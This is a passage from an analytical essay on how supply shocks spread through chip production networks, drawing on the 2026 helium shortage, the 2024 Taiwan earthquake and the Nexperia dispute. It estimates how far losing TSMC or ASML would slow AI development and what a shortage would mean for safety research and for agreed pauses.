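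All of this assumes that somebody is repairing the damage. Barker and Santos assume that industries recover within a month. A stock of chips is much less valuable against a blockade of unknown length, since it may run out before the blockade ends. It would still give a government time to decide who should get the remaining chips.

### The shape of the network

In a chip supply with hundreds of firms, one firm's bad year would usually coincide with another's good one, so the supply might seem safer than one with ten firms. Economists long used this argument to dismiss the idea that trouble in one industry could move a whole economy. If n industries of similar size suffer independent shocks, the swings in total output shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many industries means swings a tenth as large.

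*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows that whether shocks to individual industries average out depends on who supplies whom. They average out at the usual rate if no industry buys from any other, and also if every industry buys equally from all the others, so having many connections is not dangerous in itself. But in a star network, where one industry supplies all the rest, that industry's shocks reach everyone and do not average out, however many customers it has.

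Real economies are somewhere between these cases. Acemoglu and colleagues studied 1997 data on 474 American industries and found the pattern closer to a star, with a few industries supplying a disproportionate share of inputs. They estimate that swings in output shrink more slowly than 1/n^0.15. Even at that rate, a hundred times as many industries would only halve the swings.

The AI chip supply chain is even closer to a star-shaped network, with TSMC at the centre making chips for most designers. Having more chip designers would protect buyers if one designer went bankrupt, but not if TSMC shut down.

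Acemoglu and colleagues also distinguish an industry's importance to its immediate customers from its importance to its customers' customers. Two economies can look the same by the first measure and differ greatly in stability, because in one of them an industry that looks minor supplies the major suppliers. ASML ranked low in Cen and colleagues' count of partners, but it would rank much higher on a measure that also counted its customers' customers.

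The theory is less useful for estimating the size of the damage. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that producers can partly replace one input with another, and that an input's importance equals its share of spending. In the power converter example, gallium accounts for a thousandth of the cost. If 99 percent of the gallium disappeared and the manufacturer kept using the same amount of everything else, output would fall by less than half a percent under their formula (0.01^0.001 ≈ 0.995), but by 99 percent under the bottleneck rule. The second figure is far more plausible for a material with no good substitute. Their result about stars still applies to chips, but losing a cheap but essential input could do much more harm than their equations predict.

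### Decisions the models take as given

A foundry that has lost half its output will choose which customers to supply, but all these models assume that a company simply passes on whatever loss it receives. If AI chips took up a fifth of the foundry's normal production, it could fill every AI order and still have some capacity for others, leaving phone and car makers to absorb the whole loss. It could also supply those other customers first and make no AI chips. The same earthquake hitting the same factories might therefore produce an inoperability of AI chip supply anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the foundry's contracts and which government was pressuring it.

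A government might reserve chips for its own military, ban exports or suspend a rule that slowed down deliveries. These are logical dependencies in Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's terms. Petit and Lewis complain that analysts put them in a catch-all category of "human factors" and rarely include them in their assessments. Such dependencies are hard to model because A has no natural entry for how China would respond to a US decision, whereas an engineer can measure how much memory a processor needs. Rivals also react to what they expect each other to do, so developers could start racing even before anyone ran out of chips.

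Such reactions can cost more than the event that set them off. Using the inoperability model, Haimes estimated that a week-long national red alert, then the highest level of terrorism warning in the United States, would have cost about $209 billion, including the drop in consumer spending that followed. He put New York City's losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001 at about $83 billion. The model could calculate how the cost of closing businesses would spread through the economy, but Haimes had to enter the alert as an assumption, including how long it lasted and which businesses closed.

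## What real supply shocks have done to chipmaking

The inoperability model requires estimates of how long stocks will last and how quickly buyers will find another supplier. Past supply shocks give some idea of both. In 2026 a war in the Persian Gulf cut off nearly a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need and cannot replace, and this tested the industry's buffers for most of the year.

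### How the helium supply failed

Chip factories use helium to cool the back of each wafer, to find leaks and to carry other gases into the machines. Qatar normally produces about 30 percent of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas at Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefied natural gas plant. Fortune (2026) reported that the state gas company halted production on March 2 because of Iranian drone attacks. Two days later the company declared force majeure, which excuses a seller from its contracts because of events beyond its control. More strikes in mid-March caused damage that the company expected would take years to repair and would cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent.

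That lasting damage amounts to only about 4 percent of world supply (14 percent of 30 percent). The rest of the loss came from the shutdown and from Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of Qatar. A second helium plant at Ras Laffan would not have helped, because its output could not have left the Gulf either.

Taiwan looked badly exposed. It took nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Rare gases include neon and others as well as helium, and estimates for helium alone are lower. Industrial Info Resources' *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts* gives 69 percent from the Gulf states in 2024, while Firstpost's *Helium crunch looms over global chip Industry* (2026) gives only about 30 percent from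 Qatar. The 88 and 69 percent figures could both be right, but the 30 percent figure is hard to reconcile with them. South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, bought about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar.

Other governments then restricted their own exports. In April, Russia ruled that helium exports outside its trade bloc, the Eurasian Economic Union, need approval from the prime minister or a senior deputy. Interfax's *Russian govt brings in temporary authorization procedure for helium exports* (2026) reports that the official aim is to protect domestic users, such as makers of optical fibre. The rule runs until the end of 2027.

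China banned helium exports on July 10, with immediate effect and no end date. Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), said that China was a major importer and needed to secure its own supply. Trivium China's *China bans helium exports to protect domestic supply* (2026) says China imports more than 85 percent of its helium, so it probably had little to withhold from other countries. Caixin's *China Bans Helium Exports as Global Supply Crunch Hits Chipmaking Gas* (2026) names the Russian controls, which were also meant to protect domestic users, as one of the pressures behind the ban.

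The United States produces more helium than any other country and did not restrict exports. St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* that the Energy Department designated helium a critical material in October, which makes more federal financing available to producers and brings closer government monitoring. The government no longer had a stockpile to release, because Congress had ordered the sale of the federal helium system in 2013 and the industrial gas company Messer completed the purchase in 2024.

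Supply from Qatar has partly recovered since then. In late September, Qatar extended its force majeure on gas shipments into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026). By November 10, however, tankers were loading about half as much gas as before the war (gCaptain, *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels*, 2026), and exports rose further later that month (Rahman, *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began*, 2026). Gas exports are only an indirect guide to helium supply.

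### Did any factory cut production?

Some people in the industry had expected much worse. According to Tom's Hardware, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned the US Geological Survey in 2023 that a loss of helium would probably cause "shocks to the global semiconductor manufacturing industry." Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure* predicted that chipmaking could face meaningful constraints if the disruption lasted through the summer.

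It did last through the summer, and no chipmaker is known to have cut its output of advanced chips for lack of helium. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist who studies helium use, told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any plant shutting down.

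This evidence isn't conclusive. Much of it comes from companies that want to reassure their investors, and small disruptions could have occurred even without broad ones. Polar Semiconductor, which has a factory in Minnesota, said that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. Firstpost wrote in March that Sony had halted production, but it gave no source, and Sony doesn't make AI processors.

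TSMC cut output at its main factory for 28-nanometre chips, a generation more than a decade old, by over 25 percent in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Cuts 28nm Output by Over 25% Since Early 2026* (2026). It reportedly did so because it was converting the factory to make more advanced chips. Someone who looked only at the drop in output might easily have blamed the helium shortage.

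The helium shortage may have affected TSMC despite the company's record results. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports the best quarterly profit in the company's history. Revenue was $46.7 billion, up 16.2 percent on the previous quarter, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. But revenue depends on prices and product mix as well as output, and TSMC was shipping more of its advanced 2-nanometre chips. Demand also exceeded what it could make, as its chief executive, C.C. Wei, acknowledged in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026). Under those conditions, a foundry could lose 3 percent of its output to a helium shortage and still report a record quarter.

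### What the buffers did

Stocks covered the first few months. In early April TSMC held more than two months' supply and South Korea had secured about four, while Japan's inventories would have lasted only until early May, according to TrendForce's *Decoding Impact* (2026). These stocks would not have outlasted the disruption, but they gave buyers time to find other suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix signed extra long-term contracts, at higher prices, with Linde and Air Products, two industrial gas companies that get their helium mainly from the United States. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for all three.

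The gas companies had much larger stocks of helium underground. In *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Petroni and Orru quote Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply chain analyst at Moody's, as saying that existing caverns hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. Air Products drew on its cavern in Beaumont, Texas, to make up for the missing Qatari helium.

Recycling made these stocks last longer. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses at its leading factories. If a factory uses 100 units a day and recovers 85, it has to replace only 15, so a tank of 1,000 units lasts about 67 days instead of 10. Recycling therefore reduces the quantity that a buyer has to store or find elsewhere, but it doesn't make the factory less dependent on its supplier in percentage terms. If 88 percent of the fresh helium stopped arriving and the tank ran dry, the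 factory could eventually support only 12 percent of its normal use, just as it could without recycling.

Chipmakers' ability to pay probably mattered most. Helium accounts for less than 1 percent of the cost of making a wafer, so they could easily afford to pay more for it. Petroni and Orru report that spot prices more than doubled early in the war. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, expected its efforts to secure supplies to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of the year. A hospital or a university laboratory would find such a price increase much harder to absorb.

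Chip companies use about a quarter of the world's helium. If 30 of every 100 units disappear and everyone shares the loss equally, chipmakers lose 30 percent of their supply. If they instead outbid everyone else and keep all 25 of their units, other users' supply falls from 75 units to 45, a loss of 40 percent. These figures illustrate how priority works and don't estimate who went short, since stored helium softened the real loss. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) predicted in April that chipmakers would easily outbid other industries, but warned that a single missing input could still stop a production line.

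The same thing can happen inside the chip industry. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* argues that the main danger was a gradual shift of scarce advanced capacity towards the most profitable chips, not a shutdown. AI chips are among the most profitable, so their buyers would have been some of the last to suffer. The shortage could still have affected data centres through hard drives, because most drives of 10 terabytes or more are filled with helium, and at least one big manufacturer had already sold all the drives it could make in 2026.

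### Depending on American helium

Asian chipmakers got through the shortage partly by replacing one dominant supplier with another. Hutcheson estimates that the United States and Canada produced 46 percent of the world's helium in 2025 and Qatar produced 33 percent. Without Qatar, North America's share of the remaining production is about 69 percent (46 ÷ 67). Russia could supply some of the rest, but only with its government's permission.

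TSMC's helium supply is now less vulnerable to a war in the Persian Gulf and more vulnerable to an American export ban or a hurricane in Texas. Linde and Air Products both store helium in caverns at Beaumont, near the Gulf of Mexico, so one storm could interrupt deliveries from both.

The United States has good reason to keep exporting helium, since American companies are the largest buyers of TSMC's advanced chips. But it now has legal control over another input that Taiwan and South Korea need, whether or not it intended to. Audrey Robertson, the assistant energy secretary responsible for critical minerals, said that helium "could be a single point of failure" for American industry, though the description now fits that industry's Asian suppliers better.

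### Measuring the damage after disasters

One shortage can't show how supply shocks usually turn out. Economists have looked for a general pattern in natural disasters, which hit some suppliers and spare others regardless of how well their customers are doing.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied listed American companies from 1978 to 2013. They worked out who supplied whom from the companies' disclosures of their largest customers, which accounting rules require. When a major hurricane, flood, earthquake or other disaster hit a supplier's county, they compared the sales of that supplier's customers with the sales of companies whose suppliers had escaped.

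When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. This is a large effect, given that the suppliers typically provided only a small part of what their customers bought. Barrot and Sauvagnat estimate that for each dollar of sales a supplier lost, its customers lost about $2.40.

The damage depended on whether the input was specific, meaning hard to buy from anyone else. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specificity in three ways: whether the supplier's industry sold differentiated rather than standard goods, how much the supplier spent on research, and how many patents it held. Customers lost substantial sales when the disrupted supplier was specific, and little or nothing otherwise. The customers' other suppliers also lost sales, as the bottleneck rule predicts, because a bicycle maker that runs out of wheels stops ordering frames.

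Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions: Evidence from the Great East Japan Earthquake*, used a credit-reporting company's records of the suppliers and customers of hundreds of thousands of Japanese firms to trace the effects of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. The disaster did most of its damage in four prefectures that produce less than 5 percent of Japan's output. For firms elsewhere, having a supplier in the disaster area reduced sales growth over the following year by about 3.6 percentage points, and having a customer there reduced it by about 2.9. Firms that dealt with the area only through other firms were also affected.

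Carvalho and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to add up these effects, and estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. That is modest for one of the most powerful earthquakes ever recorded, but the national total includes many industries unconnected to the affected firms.

Annual figures can also hide a sharp loss in the first few months. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) used monthly data to show that, after the same earthquake, the output of Japanese companies' American subsidiaries fell roughly in proportion to their imports from Japan. This suggests that the subsidiaries could hardly replace the missing parts in the short run, which supports using the bottleneck rule for the early months.

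### An earthquake in Taiwan and a seizure in the Netherlands

On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck near Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast. TSMC evacuated some factories and stopped machines for inspection. It reported that more than 70 percent of its equipment was working again within ten hours and all of it by the end of the third day. No extreme ultraviolet lithography machine was damaged. TSMC scrapped some unfinished wafers, at a cost of about NT$3 billion (roughly $92 million), but expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

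TSMC had clearly prepared well. It was also lucky that the earthquake struck on the other side of the island from its factories, across a mountain range. The episode shows that TSMC can restart undamaged machines quickly, but it is little evidence of how long replacing wrecked ones would take.

Nexperia is a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips, many of which cost a few cents, for cars and other products. A dispute over Nexperia began on September 30, 2025, when the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of the company's major decisions, citing fears that its owner would move technology and production out of Europe. On October 4, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its European-made chips to China for packaging, so neither government could keep the whole production line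 running by itself.

Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test replacements before relying on them, and many had little stock. China began to allow exemptions in early November, after talks between the American and Chinese presidents, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. Even then, a dispute between the company's European and Chinese branches continued to disrupt supply.

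This outcome was much worse than the outcome of the helium shortage, even though Nexperia's chips have substitutes and helium does not. The carmakers had neither large stocks nor a replacement they could use immediately.

### If the missing supplier were TSMC or ASML

The helium shortage supports some optimism about raw materials. Chipmakers can outbid other users of almost any cheap material and store enough to last until they find another source. Helium from Texas works as well as helium from Qatar if it is pure enough. But a processor designed for TSMC's factories needs months of engineering work before Samsung or Intel can make it.

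Outbidding other customers would also achieve much less. After the loss of Qatar's helium, about 70 percent of world supply remained, nearly three times what the chip industry uses. If Taiwan still makes 92 percent of the most advanced processors, as in the 2021 study that Akimitsu cites, losing its factories would leave 8 percent. AI developers could buy all of it and still have only a small part of what they need. Even if new factories abroad have since doubled or tripled that share, the shortage would be far worse than any helium shortage has been.

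Stocks of finished chips are unlikely to fill the gap for long. TSMC could keep two months of helium because helium is cheap and does not become obsolete. AI chips are harder to stockpile because they are expensive, newer models soon overtake them, and customers were already asking for more than TSMC could make in 2026.

Recovery would take years if the machines themselves were lost, for example in a war over Taiwan. 张 reports that TSMC plans to start production at an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, but that schedule assumes TSMC is operating normally and building near its own engineers and suppliers. Wei said in June that TSMC was already short of equipment for advanced chips because the equipment makers lacked components. If TSMC had to replace several factories at once, it would wait a long time for machines that only ASML can build.

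The sudden loss of ASML would have a slower effect. Expansion would suffer first. Foundries would still have their existing lithography machines, so they would keep producing chips until those machines needed parts or repairs that nobody else could provide. None of these cases involved that kind of loss, though the equipment shortage of 2026 is a mild version of it.

The disaster studies show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. TSMC and ASML are specific suppliers by every measure Barrot and Sauvagnat used, so their customers should expect unusually large losses. But the average loss of two or three percentage points comes from companies that mostly had other suppliers and got the damaged one back, so it is probably far too low for a customer like Nvidia, which gets nearly all its processors from TSMC.

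An export ban might be easier to recover from than a fire, because the factories would still be intact. Nexperia's customers began to get relief about a month after China blocked exports, once the governments had started negotiating. The length of a ban on TSMC's or ASML's products would likewise depend on what the governments involved wanted in return.

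## Would a loss of supply pause AI development?

A chip shortage could slow AI development without stopping it. In a slowdown, developers still produce more capable models, but later. In an involuntary halt, they can't produce them at all. In an agreed pause, they have enough chips but hold back under a treaty or law that also binds their rivals. Losing a supplier could directly cause a slowdown or a halt, but it would lead to an agreed pause only if governments chose to negotiate one.

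The most severe case is the loss of everything TSMC makes in Taiwan, which includes most of the world's leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Even this loss would only stop new chips from arriving, and the chips already in data centres would work as well as before.

### Thirteen months of sales

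How long developers could continue without new chips depends partly on how the existing stock compares with yearly sales. Chips vary greatly in power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. A chip that can do twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

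Suppose chip sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year and the current yearly rate is s. The rate t years ago would then be s × 2.5^(−t), and all past sales would add up to s ÷ ln 2.5, or about 1.09s. That is only about 13 months of sales at the current rate.

The table below sets the present stock at 1, so current sales are about 0.92 a year. The middle row assumes that factories outside Taiwan keep sales at a fifth of that rate. They could do roughly that if their share of advanced manufacturing has doubled or tripled from 8 percent in 2021.

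| Supply of new chips | Stock now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Sales at 20% of the current rate | 1 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| No new chips | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two years after a total loss of chip supply, developers would therefore have about a sixth of the computing power they had expected, but no less than they had when the supply stopped.

Actual sales data give a similar ratio. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI's figures for individual chips add up to about 3.9 million in the third quarter alone, so the stock equaled about 12 months of sales at that rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock would reach about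 50 million by the end of 2026.

These figures are for chips sold, which operators can take months to install. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If supply had stopped then, the computing power in use would still have grown by between a quarter and two-thirds as operators installed the chips they had already bought.

TSMC would also have unfinished chips. According to Epoch AI, it makes the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship and packages them about 8 weeks before. If an earthquake wrecked the factories that print the wafers but spared the packaging lines, finished chips could keep shipping for nearly four months, whereas a blockade would trap the chips in Taiwan.

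The table also assumes that no chips wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips either, because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small share of the total. That would gradually stop being true if no new chips arrived. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. If every chip lasted exactly four, 4 percent of the chips running when supply stopped would be gone after one year, 14 percent after two, 38 percent after three and all after four. Operators would probably run old chips for longer if they couldn't buy better ones, but a total loss of supply could still eventually turn a slowdown into an involuntary halt.

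### The 2023 case for a long delay

A few years ago, losing Taiwan looked like a much bigger obstacle to advanced AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimated a 0.4 percent chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work for no more than human labor costs. The estimate came from multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary conditions, each given the ones before it.

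"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten conditions that would all have to be met for transformative AI to arrive by that date. One is that no war derails progress, which the paper gives a 70 percent chance. Its main example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Even if the invasion didn't start a wider war, the paper argues, the sanctions imposed in response would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. Even without such a disaster, the paper gives a 46 percent chance that the supply of chips and power could grow enough for transformative AI.

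The risk of war has little effect on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's final estimate. Raising the probability that war does not derail AI development from 70 to 100 percent increases their estimated chance of transformative AI by 2043 from 0.4 to about 0.6 percent. They also treat war as a cause of delay rather than a permanent barrier, and for 2100 they raise the 70 percent figure to 90 percent because there would be decades to recover. They expected transformative AI to arrive close to 2043, if at all, and they advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to reduce the estimated risk of derailment substantially.

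An invasion of Taiwan could still come before advanced AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, points out that most AI forecasts either leave out a conflict over Taiwan or assume that AI would cause it. When the essay appeared, users of the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at around 37 percent. That figure doesn't cover blockades, which could also stop chip exports.

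The biggest change since 2023 is in the number of chips that would survive such a war in data centres around the world. Nvidia and Google sold about 400,000 H100-equivalents between the start of 2022 and the end of March 2023, according to Epoch AI's data, which leave out smaller makers in those years. OpenAI alone had that much computing power by the end of 2024. By the end of 2025, sales had reached 20 million, fifty times as many, so a developer cut off from new chips now would have far more to work with than one cut off in early 2023.

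A shortage would still delay the outcome Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting, in which AI does most of the world's work, because that would take far more chips than training one model. But they acknowledge that cost and scale matter little if an AI system could cause a catastrophe by doing a single exceptional task, such as designing a virus. A loss of supply would therefore do more to delay mass automation than to prevent one developer from building a dangerous model.

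### Working with a fixed stock

A leading developer could expand even if the world's stock of chips stayed the same, by taking over chips that others now use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together used less than half of the computing power running at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and systems such as Instagram's recommendation algorithm.

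OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of AI computing power. If their share rose from 20 to 100 percent, their computing power would grow fivefold. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, so this would replace around 14 months of normal growth. The two companies could hardly take everything, but large transfers already happen. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

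This reserve is shrinking as the leading developers grow. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a fifth of the world's computing power. Their computing power grows 33 percent faster than the world total, so they use about 80 percent of it within five years. A shortage in 2030 might therefore slow them much sooner than a shortage now would.

Developers could also get more out of each chip. Epoch AI suggests that scarce computing power may push companies to run their models more efficiently, and expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. Progress with a fixed stock of chips would then depend on how much of it comes from better methods rather than more hardware.

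*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another forum essay, simulates an invasion under two rules for how a company's rate of progress depends on its computing power. Under the first, the rate is proportional to computing power. Under the second, it is proportional to the square root, so four times the computing power only doubles the rate. The square-root rule draws on an estimate, from a forecast called *AI 2027*, that better algorithms produced about half of past progress and more computing power the other half. The simulation relies on too many guesses for its dates to be reliable, but the stock calculation can use the same rules.

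One unit is the progress made in a year with today's stock of chips. Under the proportional rule, two years of undisturbed supply produce (6.25 − 1) ÷ 0.916 = 5.7 units, because the stock keeps growing. With no new chips, progress stays at one unit a year, so reaching 5.7 units takes 5.7 years. The slowdown is much milder under the square-root rule.

| Supply of new chips | Time needed, proportional rule | Time needed, square-root rule |
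|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 2 years | 2 years |
| Sales at 20% of the current rate | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| No new chips | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |

In all of these cases, developers would keep making more capable models. The calculation overstates leading developers' computing power by ignoring chips that wear out, and understates it by ignoring any chips they take over from other users. The second error is probably larger in the first year or two.

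AI systems that help with research make the effect harder to estimate. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. Better assistants could help researchers improve models without extra hardware. But the assistants also run on AI chips, so a company using many of them would have to divide its chips between running them, training new models and serving customers. The essay on the Taiwan invasion argues that once AI systems do the research themselves, the amount of research will be proportional to the computing power spent on it. If so, the proportional rule will become more accurate as AI takes over more of the work, and losing new chips will slow AI development more.

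### How long it would take to replace TSMC

Published estimates of the replacement time differ widely. According to one report cited in the essay on Taiwan war timelines, other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. According to a discussion cited in the same essay, world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The two estimates seem to measure different things, since Samsung or Intel might match TSMC's technology long before anyone had rebuilt its capacity.

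Even matching TSMC's technology could be slow. Toews (2023), in *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, wrote that Samsung would need years, at best, to reach TSMC's output of AI chips. He cited estimates that up to 80 percent of TSMC's most advanced chips worked when they came off the line, compared with 10 to 20 percent of Samsung's when it began making chips of that generation in 2022. Those figures are old, but any new factory would face the same problem. Even with the same machines as TSMC, it would need people who know how to run them well, and many of those people live in Taiwan.

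If 20 months passed without new chips, developers would have about 22 percent of the computing power they would otherwise have had (1 ÷ 2.5^1.67 ≈ 0.22). The gap after ten or fifteen years is much harder to estimate, because computing power might not keep growing at the same rate for that long. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 percent of the world's output. Growth in leading developers' computing power may slow within a few years even if TSMC's production is not disrupted.

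TSMC's factories in Arizona are the most obvious replacement because they already use the company's methods. In 2023, Toews reported plans for two factories there that would make 600,000 wafers a year, less than 5 percent of TSMC's total output of 13 million. That comparison is too pessimistic for AI, since the total includes wafers for much simpler chips. TSMC has also enlarged its plans, saying in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips.

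But Arizona doesn't yet cover the whole process. In October 2025, when Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell processors made there, the processors still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby and said in 2025 that production would start in early 2028. Until Arizona has enough packaging capacity, a blockade of Taiwan could leave American factories with finished processors and no way to join them to their memory. Intel has packaging lines in New Mexico, but they use different methods, so Nvidia would have to adapt its designs.

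Under the bottleneck rule, if factories outside Taiwan could fabricate 20 percent of the processors but package only 5 percent, AI developers would get 5 percent. The middle rows of both tables are therefore probably optimistic for the first year.

Chips from older factories could make up some of the loss. Toews points out that companies in the United States, Europe and Israel can make earlier generations of processors, though these need more electricity and money for the same work. The H100, released in 2022, does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, according to Epoch AI. Some of that improvement would remain, because it came from better designs and less precise arithmetic, which engineers could also use in chips made by an older process.

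Huawei's AI chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and might keep arriving, but they accounted for only about 3 percent of the computing power sold in the third quarter of 2025.

The time needed to replace TSMC's output would probably depend more on how it was lost than on which company tried to replace it. After a short blockade, TSMC could restart undamaged machines once fuel and materials arrived. If a war destroyed the factories and scattered the engineers, restoring the old volume would probably take much longer than 20 months. Fifteen years seems long given how much AI companies would pay for chips, but no precedent rules it out.

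### Would progress jump when the chips came back?

Opponents of pausing AI often argue that a pause would only store up progress for later. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, and when it ended, developers would apply them all at once to a large amount of new hardware. Models would then improve so suddenly that safety researchers and governments couldn't keep up. This "overhang argument" could also apply to a chip shortage.

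Methods would indeed keep improving, and scarcity would give developers a stronger reason to look for efficiencies. But discoveries might come more slowly than usual, because researchers test their ideas by training and running models, which takes chips.

Developers might not wait for new chips to use the improvements. A developer that found a way to train a model with half the computing power would use it immediately. Suppose that each year the stock of chips normally grows 2.5-fold and better methods triple what a developer can do with each chip (the tripling is only illustrative). Effective computing power then rises 7.5-fold in a normal year and threefold in a year without new chips. When supply returns to normal, progress speeds up, but only to its earlier pace of 7.5-fold a year.

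Some methods might pay off only at a scale that developers couldn't reach during the shortage, and these could cause a real jump. But there are probably few such methods, because the world already has tens of millions of H100-equivalents, and a developer that badly wanted to try a very large training run could rent more chips or divert its own from other work.

A jump also requires the chips to return quickly. If TSMC restarted after two years at its old rates of sales and growth, the world's stock would grow 2.5-fold in the first year, as it would in any other year. For the stock to grow about tenfold in that year, chip production would have to resume at 6.25 times the old rate, as if the disruption had never happened. That is very unlikely if a war has destroyed the factories, but more plausible after an export ban, when a foundry might have kept expanding or stored the chips it couldn't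 sell. Developers would also have had time to build power stations and data halls, so they could install the chips faster than usual.

Even after a tenfold jump, developers would have less computing power than they would have had without the disruption. The stock would have grown 15.6-fold over three undisturbed years, compared with 10.4-fold over two years without chips and one very fast year. The danger would come from the speed of the increase. A researcher working on a theory of how to control advanced AI would still gain time from the shortage, but one who has to study each new model before the next arrives might have less time for that work once chips became plentiful.

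The overhang argument is stronger against an agreed pause. If a treaty stopped developers from training more capable models for two years but let TSMC keep selling chips, the stock of chips would grow 6.3-fold, and all of it would be available when the treaty ended. A treaty could avoid this by also limiting chip production, or by ending the pause in stages.

### What safety researchers would gain

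A chip shortage would slow developers who would refuse to sign a treaty or would cheat on one. It would need no inspectors, and nobody could end it by withdrawing. Developers could start training the same day their government left an agreed pause, but rebuilding a destroyed foundry would take years.

The extra time would be less useful if safety researchers couldn't get chips. They need computing power to test models' behaviour and study their inner workings, and in a shortage they would be bidding against companies with paying customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, even though no supply had been lost. Toews expected prices to soar if Taiwan's factories stopped, which would favour giants such as Google and make it hard for start-ups to train models. University laboratories and small safety organisations would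 presumably face the same difficulty.

An agreed pause could instead free chips for safety work, because developers that had stopped training larger models would have some to spare and a treaty could reserve a share of them. The treaty could also set research goals that had to be met before training resumed. During a shortage, developers would keep improving their models with whatever chips they had, and training would speed up again whenever deliveries recovered, whether or not the safety research was finished. Researchers also could not plan a three-year programme around a blockade that might end the next month.

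But governments would have to agree on a pause first. The distribution of chips makes this a little easier, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the stock. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

That agreement would be hardest to reach if the two countries were fighting over Taiwan. The essay on Taiwan war timelines warns that wartime leaders who came to see AI as a matter of national security might attack chip factories and data centres and start secret AI projects, leaving little room for safety research or coordination. An earthquake could destroy the same factories without giving either government a new reason to distrust the other. The two governments could then negotiate limits on AI development during the years of reconstruction, before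 large numbers of new chips arrived.

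## Would it make developers race?

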